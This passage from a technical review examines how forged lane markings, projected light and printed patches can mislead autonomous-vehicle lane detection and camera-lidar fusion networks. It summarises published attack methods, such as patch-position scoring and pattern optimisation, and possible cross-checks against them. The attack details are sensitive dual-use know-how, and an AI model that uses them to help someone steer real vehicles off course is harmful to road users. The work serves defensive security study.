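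Suppose forged lines move the detected lane one full lane (3.6 meters) to the left and the road estimate shifts with it. The lead vehicle, still in the true lane, now appears 3.6 meters to the right of the detected lane center. The software would assign it to the right-hand neighboring lane, subtract a lane width from its position, and produce a path that matches the false lane exactly. After this step, the path and the detected lane can differ by at most half a lane width (1.8 meters), and in that case the software might ignore the path because the vehicle could belong to either of two lanes. The 99% accuracy figure for assigning vehicles to lanes comes from ordinary roads, so it doesn't cover this situation.

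The car could avoid the mistake by remembering which lane each vehicle was in before the markings changed. A forged shift would then look as if all the surrounding vehicles had moved one lane to the right at the same moment, which is very unlikely. Oncoming vehicles would also help on a two-lane road, because their paths mark a lane that the car must not enter. Elster and Henrysson exclude oncoming vehicles so that they don't corrupt the estimate of the car's own lane, but a separate check could use them.

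### Lane changes and exits

The assumption that vehicles keep to their lanes often fails. In 35 minutes of real traffic, Schön and colleagues counted 38 lane departures by vehicles ahead. Software that gives too much weight to each vehicle's path mistakes lane changes for bends, but giving it too little weight makes the software respond late to real bends.

Schön and colleagues' solution is to trust vehicles until one appears to leave its lane. At each step, the software multiplies the unexpected change in the vehicle's direction by its distance, which gives an unexpected sideways displacement $s_t$. It then updates a running total:

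$$g_t = g_{t-1} + s_t - \nu$$

The allowance $\nu$ cancels small deviations, and the total returns to zero if it becomes negative. If $\nu$ were 0.3 meters, for example, a steady displacement of 0.5 meters would add 0.2 meters to the total at each step. Once the total passes a threshold, the software treats the vehicle as leaving its lane and relies on it less for about as long as a lane change takes. The software also recalculates the road from stored measurements, starting from when the deviation began.

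The method detected 35 of the 38 departures but also raised 27 false alarms, mostly in sharp turns. This is a reasonable trade-off for ordinary driving, because a false alarm only makes the estimate slightly worse, while a missed lane change can distort it badly.

A forged marking can cause the same logic to give more weight to the wrong source. If the camera reports a false bend to the left and the lead vehicle continues straight, the vehicle appears to be leaving its lane to the right. The software would then rely less on the vehicle's path, even though that path follows the real lane.

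Hammarstrand and colleagues' system has a similar weakness. It ignores any vehicle whose heading differs too much from that of the predicted road. With their settings, the limit is about 5.5° at 45 meters ahead. If the predicted road already had a false bend with a radius of 200 meters, its heading there would differ by about 13° from that of a vehicle driving straight, and the system would discard the vehicle. It would keep the vehicle only if the false bend had a radius of more than about 470 meters, so the system is most likely to discard evidence of the error when the false bend is sharp, and therefore most dangerous.

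Fatemi, Hammarstrand and colleagues instead estimate the road and decide whether each vehicle is changing lanes in the same calculation, which gave a more accurate road estimate in some scenarios. For checking the camera, the number of vehicles that leave the detected lane is probably a better guide. It is ordinary for one vehicle to leave, but if several do so in the same direction at the same place, the detected lane is more likely to be wrong.

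Exits are an exception, since several vehicles may take the same ramp. None of these methods models a fork in the road, and a forged line leading towards a ramp could match the paths of the vehicles taking it. Elster and Henrysson's software rejected a large proportion of vehicle paths on the highway, and they attribute this to lane changes, exits and forks.

### Who is driving the vehicle ahead?

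Human drivers provide good independent evidence against a dirty road patch because they can still see the true lane lines. They probably also do so against many projected lines, if the real lines remain visible. They are less reliable against a plain line of tape or paint on a poorly marked road, because it may look real to them too.

The vehicle ahead may also be steering itself. If it runs the same lane detection software as the car behind, a patch that makes one car detect a false bend in the lane may do the same to the other. The lead vehicle would then follow the false lane, and its path would appear to confirm the second car's error. The same kind of common-cause failure kept the Camry's lane departure warning from sounding, though in that case it occurred within a single car.

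The risk depends on how common the software is and how many vehicles the car can observe. Suppose 10% of vehicles on a road steer with the same vulnerable software and are mixed at random with the rest. A single lead vehicle would have that software 10% of the time. Among three vehicles, two or more would have it only about 3% of the time, so a majority would usually be right. But a line of trucks from one operator would not be a random mix, and all of them might follow the same false lane.

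Drivers influence each other as well. Several may move over together to avoid a pothole or a stopped vehicle, so three matching paths are not always three separate pieces of evidence.

### When the track comes from the same camera

A forged road marking does not necessarily affect vehicle detection, even when it uses the same camera as lane detection, because detecting vehicles involves finding upright objects rather than lines on the road. But mud, glare or a light aimed at the lens could disrupt both kinds of detection. If a single neural network performs both, a pattern designed to disrupt one might also disrupt the other.

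Radar reduces this dependence, but the studies above don't remove it. Elster and Henrysson use a vehicle's path only if both the camera and the radar detect the vehicle, so losing the camera would also mean losing the path. Hammarstrand and colleagues use vehicle positions that a supplier's system has already calculated from both sensors. García-Fernández and colleagues used a similar system but had no access to the details of its calculation. They treated its outputs as independent measurements, while acknowledging that this assumption was not valid. A designer who wants to check the camera would do better to track vehicles by radar alone, even if the tracking is somewhat less accurate.

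The lead vehicle can also carry the attack, as in the rear-patch attack mentioned earlier, which Sato and colleagues call RAP-ALC. This attack doesn't require any change to the road, so road crews would find no trace of it afterwards.

The printed patch should not alter the lead vehicle's radar track. If an attacker had stuck it on a stranger's truck, the truck would probably continue along the true lane, and its path would differ from the lane the camera detected. But an attacker driving the lead vehicle could drift in the same direction as the false lane, so that the radar track matched the camera's detection. The check would then need at least one other vehicle, or a guardrail, for comparison.

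Some production systems follow the vehicle ahead when they lose the lane lines. These are even easier to mislead, because the driver ahead can do it without a patch.

### Empty roads and lost vehicles

An attacker can wait for an empty road, where there are no vehicle paths to check against. Even without an attack, traffic may be absent where a car most needs it. Elster and Henrysson tested their system on four snow-covered rural drives. Two had no vehicle paths, and a third had very few. In one drive, which had no traffic or map data and where snow covered almost all the lane markings and road edges, the estimated lane center was inaccurate at every distance. Schön and colleagues found a milder form of this problem on a clear road. When no vehicle was ahead, their system could reliably detect a bend only after the car had entered it.

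A car can also lose the lead vehicle because it has already begun to steer wrongly. This appears to have happened in the fatal crash of a Tesla Model X in Mountain View, California, on March 23, 2018, although that crash involved no forged marking. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* describes the car traveling on Autopilot in the second lane from the left of US Highway 101. As it approached an exit on the left, it moved into the gore, the paved area between the main lanes and the ramp, and hit a damaged crash barrier.

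CollisionWeek's *NTSB says Tesla crash investigation demonstrates limitations todays ADAS systems* (2020) gives most of the timeline, and GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash* adds what the car was tracking in the gore area.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 to 6 seconds | The Tesla follows another vehicle at 64 to 66 mph, about 83 feet (25 m) behind it |
| 5.9 seconds | Autosteer begins steering left, towards the gore |
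| 3.9 seconds | The cruise control no longer detects a vehicle ahead, and the Tesla speeds up from 61.9 mph towards its set speed of 75 mph |
| 3.5 seconds | The Tesla is nearly centered in the gore and tracking the lines on both sides |
| 0 seconds | The Tesla hits the barrier at about 71 mph |

The two lines bordering the gore were real, but together they looked like a lane, as the two stripes of sunlight did in the canopy experiment. The lead vehicle could have provided evidence against that lane. The cruise control apparently still detected the lead vehicle for two seconds after Autosteer began steering left, during which the Tesla traveled about 56 meters. At a distance of 25 meters, the error budget above totals about 0.33 meters, which is small enough to reveal the Tesla's steady movement out of the real lane if the lead vehicle stayed in it.

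The accounts do not establish where the lead vehicle went. It most likely continued along the highway while the Tesla moved out from behind it. If so, the Tesla lost the lead vehicle because of the steering error, and the cruise control then accelerated because the road ahead appeared clear. The driver did not brake or steer, and the NTSB concluded that a cell phone game had probably distracted him.

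A car that loses sight of the lead vehicle could keep that vehicle's path in memory. It could also keep tracking the lead vehicle even if it now places that vehicle in the next lane. A stored path runs out quickly, however. If the gap was still about 25 meters when the Tesla lost the vehicle, the remaining path would have lasted 0.9 seconds.

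## How are the sources combined, and how much does the camera decide?

A car has to combine evidence from its cameras, lidar, radar and tracked vehicles into one estimate of the lane to steer by. If it averages their estimates, the source that is normally most accurate gets the most weight, and a forged marking that shifts that source's estimate will shift the result almost as much. If a neural network combines the sensor data internally, it is hard to tell how much the camera counts, and there may be no separate lidar estimate to compare with the camera's.

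### Where the sensors meet

Researchers classify fusion by the stage at which it combines sensor data. *End-to-End 3-D Spatiotemporal Perception with Multimodal Fusion and V2X Collaboration* (2025) calls the stages early, intermediate and late. They correspond roughly to data-level, feature-level and decision-level fusion.

Data-level fusion joins the measurements before any software looks for lanes in them. For example, software can give each laser point the color of the matching camera pixel and then search the colored points for lines. Luo and colleagues tried this with the lidar network from their 2022 paper, and its F-score rose only from 53.8 with lidar alone to 54.3. They also tried attaching labels from a camera network that marked which pixels belonged to lane lines, but this lowered the score to 51.5, probably because the labels were poor.

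In feature-level fusion, a neural network converts each sensor's data into features, which are lists of numbers describing each part of the scene, and then combines them. Many designs combine the features on a shared overhead grid, which *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes as the mainstream approach to detecting objects with cameras and lidar.

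In decision-level fusion, each sensor produces its own lane estimate, and the software then combines the estimates. A cross-check also needs separate estimates, but it uses the lidar's only to accept or reject the camera's.

### Averaging two lanes

The standard way to average two measurements is inverse-variance weighting, which gives each one a weight proportional to one over the square of its typical error. Suppose the camera locates the lane center with a typical error $\sigma_C$ of 0.10 meters and the lidar with an error $\sigma_L$ of 0.20 meters. These are illustrative figures, and real sensors may be closer to each other. The camera's weight is

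$$w_C=\frac{1/\sigma_C^2}{1/\sigma_C^2+1/\sigma_L^2}=\frac{100}{100+25}=0.8$$

and the lidar's is 0.2. The average has a typical error of about 0.09 meters, slightly better than the camera alone. No other weighting does better, provided the two errors are unrelated and each averages out to zero.

A forged marking violates that condition because it shifts the camera's lane in the same direction in every frame. The formula still weights the camera by its ordinary error, so a line forged 1.0 meter to the side moves the fused lane by 0.8 meters. A car 1.8 meters wide in the middle of a 3.5-meter lane has 0.85 meters to spare on each side, so this shift would leave it 5 centimeters inside the line. Sato and colleagues used a highway margin of 0.735 meters, and with that margin the car would cross the line.

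Improving the camera makes this worse. If its ordinary error fell to 0.05 meters, its weight would rise to 0.94, and the same forged line would move the fused lane by 0.94 meters. Other sources can also be weighted more unevenly. Elster and Henrysson weight a lane line 19 to 1 over a vehicle's path, so a 1.0-meter shift in the line would move a weighted average of the two by 0.95 meters.

Averaging over time delays the error but doesn't remove it. If each new frame moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards the latest measurement, the estimate has moved 89% of the way after ten frames, which is half a second at 20 frames a second.

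### A limit on disagreement

Before averaging, software can check whether the two lanes are close enough to describe the same road. The difference between them has a typical error of

$$\sqrt{0.10^2+0.20^2}\approx 0.22\text{ meters}$$

A common rule, called a three-sigma gate, rejects any difference larger than three standard deviations, which here is 0.67 meters. The gate flags the 1.0-meter shift, but it doesn't show which sensor is wrong, because the difference would be the same if the camera were right and the lidar's lane had moved 1.0 meter the other way.

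A forged shift of 0.60 meters passes the gate and moves the fused lane by 0.48 meters. The car in the example would still have 0.37 meters to spare, which leaves much less room for an ordinary steering error or a gust of wind. If the car used the lidar only for a cross-check, it would follow the camera's lane and shift by the full 0.60 meters. Averaging reduces the effect of a forged line that escapes detection, but it also lets lidar errors move the car, which a cross-check prevents.

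These examples leave out the sensors' random errors, which can push a difference over the limit or keep it under. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a single comparison would flag the 1.0-meter shift about 93% of the time and the 0.60-meter shift about 38% of the time. The gate would also raise a false alarm about once in 370 comparisons, or about every 37 seconds at ten comparisons a second.

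Averaging ten comparisons with unrelated errors would allow a much tighter limit of 0.21 meters, but a designer can't tighten it indefinitely because averaging doesn't remove constant errors.

Separate detectors also disagree for reasons that a simple error model leaves out. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same driving scenes. Both found 37.8% of the labeled vehicles, people and other objects. The camera alone found 8.6%, the lidar alone 22.4%, and neither found the rest. The detectors therefore disagreed on 45% of the objects that at least one of them found, with no attack involved. Many of these objects were small or distant, and lane lines may be easier to match. But a gate that compares two positions doesn't help when only one sensor reports a position.

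### Three sources and a median

With three independent sources, the car can use the median, or middle, estimate. Suppose a forged marking shifts the camera's estimate 1.0 meter to the left of the true lane center, while the lidar's estimate is 0.10 meters to the left and a third source's is 0.05 meters to the right. The median is 0.10 meters to the left. If the third source had the same ordinary error as the lidar, inverse-variance weighting would give 0.68 meters to the left.

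Even if the camera's lane were 3 meters off, the median would still be 0.10 meters, because the attacker can only make the car use whichever of the other two answers is closer to the false lane. If both have a typical error of 0.20 meters, that shifts the result by about 0.11 meters on average. But the car loses some accuracy in ordinary driving, because the median does not give the camera more weight for its smaller error.

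The median protects the car only if at least two of the three answers are unaffected. Reflective tape may mislead both the camera and the lidar, and the median would follow the tape. Three cameras would all detect the same false line. If heavy rain kept the lidar from detecting a lane, the car would have only two sources and no way to determine which was right.

Finding a third source is also difficult. Radar can detect a guardrail, but the car can't locate the lane from it without knowing the width of the shoulder. Other vehicles' paths are available only when there is traffic. *ReSMap* (2026) uses stored satellite images as a backup for the cameras. Such images are a promising third source because they wouldn't show a forged marking added after they were taken. But ReSMap combines satellite and camera features inside a neural network, so it doesn't produce three separate lane estimates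 from which to take a median.

### What lane networks gain from fusion

Most published lane networks that use both camera and lidar fuse features from the two sensors. *Deep Multi-Sensor Lane Detection* (Bai, Mattyus and colleagues, 2019) merged five lidar scans into an overhead image of height and intensity. One network estimated the height of the road from that image, and the software projected the camera picture onto the estimated surface so that the views lined up. Another network processed the two views in separate branches, joined the branches partway through, and calculated how far each 5-centimeter square of road was from the nearest lane line.

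*M2-3DLaneNet* (Luo and colleagues, 2022) uses lidar distances to place camera features in three dimensions, then combines them with lidar features on an overhead grid at four levels of detail. *DV-3DLane* (Luo, Cui and Li, 2024) keeps both a forward view and an overhead view, and exchanges features between them at an early stage.

| System and test | Camera | Lidar | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Multi-Sensor Lane Detection, highway | 78.8 | 82.9 | 84.0 |
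| Deep Multi-Sensor Lane Detection, city | 75.6 | 76.7 | 78.1 |
| M2-3DLaneNet, errors up to 1.5 m allowed | 53.3 | 53.8 | 60.5 |
| DV-3DLane, errors up to 0.5 m allowed | 52.9 | 54.1 | 63.5 |

The first two rows give average precision and the others give F-scores, so scores can be compared only within a row. The camera score beside M2-3DLaneNet is Persformer's. A larger version of DV-3DLane reached 65.2, 11.2 points above the best earlier camera network.

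The benefit of fusion varied considerably. In Bai and colleagues' tests, adding the camera to the lidar raised average precision by only 1.1 points on highways and 1.4 in the city. In the city, lidar alone found slightly more of the true lines to within 25 centimeters (79.0%, against 76.9% with both sensors). A designer could have kept two separate networks for a cross-check and lost little accuracy there. With DV-3DLane, using either sensor alone would have lowered the score by about 10 points.

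M2-3DLaneNet scored 59.2 over the 75-meter range without its lidar branch, while still using lidar distances to place the camera features. Restoring the branch added only 1.3 points over that range, but 4.6 over 100 meters. Within the lidar's range, much of the improvement over Persformer may therefore have come from placing the camera features more accurately, not from detecting the paint with lidar. A network like this could use its lidar to locate a forged line very precisely while relying on the camera to classify it as a lane line.

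### How the separate lidar answer disappears

DV-3DLane combines camera and lidar features in both its camera branch and its lidar branch. The branches process the image and the laser points separately for one stage. The system then calculates where each laser point would appear in the image, takes the camera features from that spot, and attaches them to the point's lidar features. The remaining layers of the lidar branch process the combined features. The system adds lidar features to the camera branch in the same way.

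A simplified layer after this exchange calculates

$$h=f(W_L F_L+W_C F_C+b)$$

where $F_L$ and $F_C$ are the lidar and camera features, $W_L$ and $W_C$ are weights learned in training, $b$ is a constant and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function. The output $h$ is a single set of numbers. If a forged marking changes $F_C$, it changes $h$ too, and later layers cannot reliably recover what the lidar features alone would have produced. The system still has a component called the lidar branch, but comparing its output with the camera's would not be an independent check.

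Luo and colleagues measured how much this early exchange improved DV-3DLane on a smaller set of recordings. The F1 score was 67.9 without the exchange, about 69 with features sent in one direction, and 70.7 with features sent in both. Keeping the branches separate at this stage would therefore lower the score by 2.8 points. The version without the exchange still combined the two sensors before reporting a lane, but a designer could add an output to its lidar branch to get a lane that the camera had not influenced. The same should be possible in Bai and colleagues' network, because its branches join later.

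Unlike the 0.8 and 0.2 in the earlier average, the learned weights have no simple interpretation. Cao and colleagues object that such weights determine how much fused object detectors rely on each sensor, and that engineers cannot inspect them before the system goes into use. According to *SARFusion* (2026), most of these detectors also combine the sensors in a fixed way and rarely adapt to each sensor's reliability in a particular scene.

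Cao and colleagues' alternative gives the camera an explicit weight at each place on the overhead grid:

$$\alpha_C=\frac{e^{s_C}}{e^{s_C}+e^{s_L}},\qquad s_m=\mathbf{w}_m^{\top}F_m+\lambda\log S_m$$

Here $m$ is either the camera ($C$) or the lidar ($L$), and $S_m$ is that sensor's expected reliability, estimated from distance, direction and the density of laser points. The vector $\mathbf{w}_m$ and the number $\lambda$ are learned. An engineer can inspect $S_m$ as a map before the system is used. The method improved four object detectors by up to 1.3 points.

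It might not help against a forged marking. Tape on the road hardly changes the distance, direction or density of laser points, so the expected reliability stays the same. The other term depends on the features themselves. If the two sensors had equal expected reliability and a clear forged line gave the camera a feature score of 2 while the lidar's was 0, the camera would get a weight of 0.88. Cao and colleagues did not test forged inputs, so this example only illustrates what the formula allows.

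### What happens when a sensor is removed

Researchers can measure how much a network depends on a sensor by removing that sensor's data. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (Hao, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports this test on two map networks that use both cameras and lidar. One was HIMap, and the other was a version of MapTR, a network that Hu and colleagues tested with cameras alone. For the test, the researchers either made every camera pixel black or reduced the lidar data to a single point, because the networks could not run with no lidar points.

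They report that MapTR's accuracy dropped by 40.0% without the cameras and 42.1% without the lidar. These are percentage points of mean average precision, not shares of the original score. MapTR's score went from 62.5 to 22.5 or 20.4, a loss of about two-thirds in each case. The breakdown by map element is more informative:

| MapTR version | Lane dividers | Road boundaries | Crosswalks | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
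| Fused, both sensors working | 62.3 | 69.3 | 55.9 | 62.5 |
| Fused, cameras removed | 18.2 | 34.4 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Fused, lidar removed | 27.4 | 13.1 | 20.7 | 20.4 |
| Separate lidar network | 31.7 | 41.8 | 26.6 | 33.4 |
| Separate camera network | 51.5 | 53.1 | 46.3 | 50.3 |

Removing the cameras did more damage to the mapping of lane dividers, which are usually painted lines, while removing the lidar did more damage to the mapping of road boundaries. This suggests that the camera has the most influence over the part of the map that a forged marking targets. Object detection may differ, since *LiteFusion* (2025) argues that fused object detectors rely too much on lidar and too little on image detail.

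The drops don't measure each sensor's share of the decision, because together they come to 82.1 points, more than MapTR's full score of 62.5. A black image is also an unfamiliar input that can itself disturb the network, so some of the loss may come from the black image rather than from the missing camera data.

The last two rows of the table matter more for a cross-check, because a network built for one sensor performed better on every map element than the fused network with the other sensor removed. A car therefore couldn't get a good lane estimate from lidar by running fused MapTR with its cameras blacked out. It would need a separate lidar network, or a fused one trained to work without cameras.

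Hao and colleagues report that HIMap's score falls by 41.5 points without lidar, from 74.3 to 32.8. Their figures for HIMap without cameras conflict. The text gives a drop of 68.9 points, which would leave a score of 5.4, but the detailed results list a score of 50.7. The lower score is more plausible, because HIMap scored 28.3 when it lost only some of its camera views, and losing all of them is unlikely to have raised the score.

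Networks that were more accurate in normal conditions did not tolerate faults better. *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested four fused map networks under 16 kinds of degraded input, including snow, missing camera views, weakened lidar data and misaligned sensors. HIMap was the most accurate with clean data but kept only 50.3% of that accuracy on average when the input was degraded, while MapTR, the least accurate with clean data, kept the most, at 55.9%.

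### Training with sensors switched off

If a network performs badly without a sensor because it has always trained with all of them, training can include examples with a sensor missing. *SafeMap* (2025) trains a map network to fill in the features of missing camera views. *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (Hao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses modality dropout, which randomly discards all the features from either the cameras or the lidar during training. For example, if the chance of discarding one of the two is 40%, and each is equally likely to be chosen, the network trains with both 60% of the time and with each one alone 20% of the time.

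Each network's score is the share of its normal accuracy that it kept under a fault. In this table, misalignment means the camera and lidar data no longer lined up in space.

| Network and fault | Ordinary training | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| MapTR, camera failure | 78.7% | 82.2% |
| HIMap, camera failure | 63.4% | 87.4% |
| MapTR, misalignment | 69.1% | 57.1% |
| HIMap, misalignment | 77.3% | 71.7% |

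Dropout helped both networks when the cameras failed, especially HIMap. But it made both worse when the sensors were working but placed the same things in different positions. It also made both worse, by about 3 points, when there were timing errors between the sensors. The complete system, which also used altered training data and a new fusion module, kept about 93% of its accuracy after a camera failure with either network, but it still did worse than the original networks when the sensors were misaligned.

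Misalignment is the closest of these tests to a forged marking, because both sensors appear to work but their data conflict. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, the rotation between the sensors was 1° to 3°. If sideways, a rotation of that size would separate the two sensors' positions for a line 20 meters ahead by 0.35 to 1.05 meters, similar to the forged shifts in the earlier examples. One possible reason for the decline, which the 2025 study did not test, is that dropout trains a network to build a whole map from either sensor, so it has two competing maps when the sensors disagree.

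Dropout could still be useful for a cross-check. A car could run the trained network again without the camera images and compare the resulting lane with the normal one. It would have to remove the images at the input. In Hao and colleagues' complete system, dropout happens after a module has exchanged information between the sensors, so the remaining lidar features may still contain some information from the camera.

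### Why a missing sensor is a different test

Two simple rules show how much tolerance of a missing sensor can differ from tolerance of a false line. If a car accepts any line that either the camera or the lidar detects, it does well in a missing-sensor test because it still has the lines from the working sensor. But it also accepts every false line that a projector puts in front of the camera. A car that accepts only lines detected by both sensors rejects the projected line, but has no lane at all as soon as one sensor fails. Real networks combine evidence in more complicated ways, but a good score in a missing-sensor test doesn't show which of these rules a network resembles.

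A network can learn to switch to the other sensor when the camera image is black or the lidar scan is empty, because these failures are easy to recognize. But a forged marking appears in a sharp, normally exposed image, so nothing triggers the switch.

Dropout training also lacks examples in which the camera's line is false and the lidar's is true, which a network would need to learn to reject the false one. When the training removes the lidar data, the camera's lane is still correct, so the network learns to accept lines without laser evidence. This might make it more likely to accept a forged line, because a projected line that the lidar cannot detect resembles a real line during a lidar failure. The strength of this effect in practice is unknown.

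Training a network on conflicts between sensors can help it handle them. Luo and colleagues disturbed the calibration between DV-3DLane's camera and lidar with random rotations of 1° to 5° and shifts of up to a centimeter. With a 70% chance of such a disturbance, the F1 score fell from 63.5 to 32.4. After training with similar disturbances, the network scored 61.5 in the same test. But a calibration error moves everything in the image relative to the laser points, so every curb, vehicle and lane line provides evidence of it, while a forged marking may change only one or two lines and leave everything else aligned.

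## What happened when fused perception was attacked through the camera alone?

Fused networks still made dangerous mistakes when attackers disturbed only their cameras, though adding a lidar usually reduced the damage. In the test closest to lane detection, a lidar prevented about 30% to 50% of the extra failures. A patch on the road barely affected four fused object detectors but made two others miss much of what was around them. None of these attacks used a forged lane marking, so they are only indirect evidence of how fused networks would respond to one.

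### Hiding a turn from the cameras

The closest evidence comes from *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*. Yang Lou and colleagues found that map networks tend to draw a fork as a straight road, then tried to cause that mistake with a flashlight or a printed patch at the roadside. Their simulated attacks changed only the camera images, and they tested one network, GeMap, with and without lidar.

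Like the later *TwinIR* attacks, these attacks aimed either to hide a turn (road straightening) or to make it appear too early (early turn).

To choose where to put the flashlight or patch, Lou and colleagues gave each possible position $p$ a score:

$$S(p)=\sum_{c}\sum_{d}\left(1-\frac{\phi}{\phi_{\max}}\right)\frac{1}{\lVert p-c\rVert^2}$$

Here $c$ is the position of a camera on the car, and $d$ is a point where one road edge begins to turn away from the other. The angle between them, measured from the camera, is $\phi$, and positions beyond a maximum angle $\phi_{\max}$ score zero. A position scores well if it is close to the camera and nearly in line with the start of the turn. At the same angle, a light 10 meters away scores four times as much as one 20 meters away.

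The program then simulated the attack from the best-scoring positions. To straighten a road, it made a false edge by copying the straight edge from the opposite side and shifting it by the width of the road, then kept the position that brought the network's map closest to this false edge. For a patch, it also adjusted the printed pattern, which required full access to the network, while the flashlight search required only the network's output.

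The test used 100 frames from nuScenes in which one road edge turned away while the other stayed fairly straight. In each frame, the attacker could place one 3,000-lumen flashlight or one 3-by-2-meter patch and query the network 400 times. Lou and colleagues counted unreachable destinations and unsafe paths, as Hu and colleagues later did.

Attacks were more effective when the flashlight's position was chosen by a targeted search than when it was chosen at random. Without an attack, the camera-only network MapTR left a destination unreachable in 27% of frames. The best of many randomly chosen positions raised this to 34%, and the targeted search raised it to 44%.

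### The same attack with a lidar added

GeMap is the most useful part of the study for judging fusion, because it allows a comparison between two versions of the same network.

| Network | Destination unreachable: no attack | Light | Patch | Unsafe path: no attack | Light | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR, cameras | 27% | 44% | 44% | 10% | 26% | 17% |
| MapQR, cameras | 17% | 30% | 26% | 18% | 31% | 29% |
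| GeMap, cameras | 19% | 36% | 39% | 10% | 26% | 21% |
| GeMap, cameras and lidar | 15% | 27% | 26% | 10% | 18% | 16% |

Lou and colleagues' main results give slightly higher figures for MapTR's unsafe paths, 27% with the light and 21% with the patch.

Under attack, the fused version of GeMap left 27% of destinations unreachable and planned 18% unsafe paths. Without interference, those figures were already 15% and 10%, so the light added 12 and 8 percentage points. MapTR left 27% of destinations unreachable without an attack.

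The lidar made GeMap less vulnerable to both attacks. In the camera-only version, the light and the patch raised the rate of unreachable destinations by 17 and 20 percentage points, compared with 12 and 11 in the fused version. The rate of unsafe paths rose by 16 and 11 points with cameras alone, and by 8 and 6 with the lidar. Each point is one frame out of 100, so chance could explain part of any one difference, but all four comparisons favor the fused network.

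Even so, at least half of the added failures remained, although the lidar data contained no false information. The attack targeted road edges, which a lidar should detect well because many of them have a physical shape it can measure. In the missing-sensor tests of fused MapTR, detecting road boundaries depended more on the lidar, and detecting lane dividers depended more on the cameras. If GeMap is similar, its lidar might do less to counter a false painted line than it did to counter a false road edge.

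The fused network's accuracy scores alone would have greatly understated the danger. Under the early-turn attack with a light, its average precision for road boundaries fell only from 60.6 to 60.3, but the share of unsafe paths rose from 10% to 18%. A small error in a critical place can affect the planned path more than a large error elsewhere. For forged markings, too, the sideways error in the lane the car is following would be a better measure than average accuracy over the whole map.

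The simulation left the lidar data unchanged. This is reasonable for a flashlight, since steady visible light should have little effect on a lidar. But a real 3 by 2 meter board would also reflect laser pulses and hide whatever was behind it. The patch results therefore apply better to a pattern projected onto an existing wall than to a board on a stand.

### Trials with a vehicle, and retraining as a defense

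Lou and colleagues also tried the attacks with a real vehicle on closed roads in an industrial park. They chose eight scenes and recorded each with and without a flashlight or a 1-meter-square patch. They then fed the images from the vehicle's six cameras to MapTR.

| Goal | No attack | Flashlight | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a turn | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Make a turn appear early | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

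The figures in the first column are errors that MapTR made by itself. In two more night scenes, the flashlight still hid the turn, but the patch no longer worked and neither method produced an early turn. In another trial, a passing vehicle briefly blocked the view of the turn and caused the same straightening error without any attack. A lidar might not have prevented that error, because the vehicle could have blocked its pulses too.

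These trials confirm that real light and printed patterns can distort a camera-based map. The researchers did not test the fused version of GeMap, and they examined only the maps, not how a car would have responded to them.

The researchers tested only one defense, more training on difficult roads. Only about a fifth to a quarter of the usable nuScenes frames had edges of different shapes, so they trained MapTR further on 2,471 such frames. Under the road-straightening attack, unreachable destinations fell from 44% to 33% with the flashlight, but only to 41% with the patch. Unsafe paths fell from 26% to 21% with the flashlight and rose from 17% to 18% with the patch.

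This improvement is modest, and some of it may come from better mapping in general. The study gives no planning results for the retrained network without an attack, so it is uncertain how much comes from better resistance. The researchers did not retrain the fused network.

### A patch on the road and six object detectors

An earlier study, *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023), put its patch on the road surface, where a forged marking would be. It attacked six detectors that fuse cameras with lidar to find vehicles, pedestrians and other objects. The networks are now several years old, so the results show how fusion failed in them but don't measure current detectors.

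Cheng and colleagues first looked for the parts of the camera image where interference would do the most harm. They replaced the original image $x$ with

$$x' = x(1-M)+pM$$

where $p$ is a computed pattern and $M$ is a mask with values between 0 and 1. A value of 0 leaves a pixel unchanged, and a value of 1 replaces it completely. The program adjusted both the pattern and the mask to minimize

$$\overline{s^2}+\lambda\,\overline{M^2}$$

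The first term is the average squared confidence score of the detected objects, and the second is the average squared value of the mask, weighted by $\lambda$. The program therefore searched for a way to make objects disappear while changing as little of the image as possible. The mask stayed high only where changes were most effective, so it mapped the network's sensitive areas.

The researchers called a network object-sensitive if its average mask value on objects was more than three times the value on the background. Four of the fused detectors met this threshold. The other two, BEVFusion-PKU and BEVFusion-MIT, were sensitive across the whole scene, including empty road.

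Cheng and colleagues then computed a 2-by-2.5-meter patch and digitally placed it on the road 7 meters in front of a car waiting at a traffic light. They used the first 245 frames of the recording to design the patch and the other 245 to test it. The table gives each detector's mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Detector | Sensors | No patch | Patch on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
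| BEVFusion-PKU | Camera and lidar | 0.824 | 0.353 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | Camera and lidar | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| DeepInteraction | Camera and lidar | 0.807 | 0.808 |
| TransFusion | Camera and lidar | 0.758 | 0.759 |
| UVTR | Camera and lidar | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| PointAugmenting | Camera and lidar | 0.724 | 0.716 |
| BEVFormer | Camera | 0.519 | 0.514 |

The patch cut BEVFusion-PKU's accuracy by more than half but did not affect DeepInteraction, though both had the same kinds of sensors. It also had almost no effect on BEVFormer, which had no lidar. So whether this patch worked depended on the design of the network rather than the presence of a lidar.

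The patch worked only at close range. In a further test on BEVFusion-PKU with a larger patch, the attack worked well from 7 to 9 meters away, weakened sharply at 9.5 meters and had almost no effect at 10. A car at 45 mph travels 9 meters in less than half a second. The dirty road patch, by contrast, covered 24 to 36 meters of road and kept misleading the lane detector as the car moved.

The object-sensitive detectors were vulnerable to patches on the objects themselves. When the researchers digitally attached a patch 1 meter square to the back of a vehicle ahead, all six fused detectors failed to recognize the vehicle reliably. Its average confidence score fell from 0.728 to 0.156, below the 0.3 required for a detection. Other objects in the scene were almost unaffected. The score from BEVFormer, a camera-only detector, fell further, from 0.955 to 0.095, so lidar reduced the attack's effect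 but did not prevent it.

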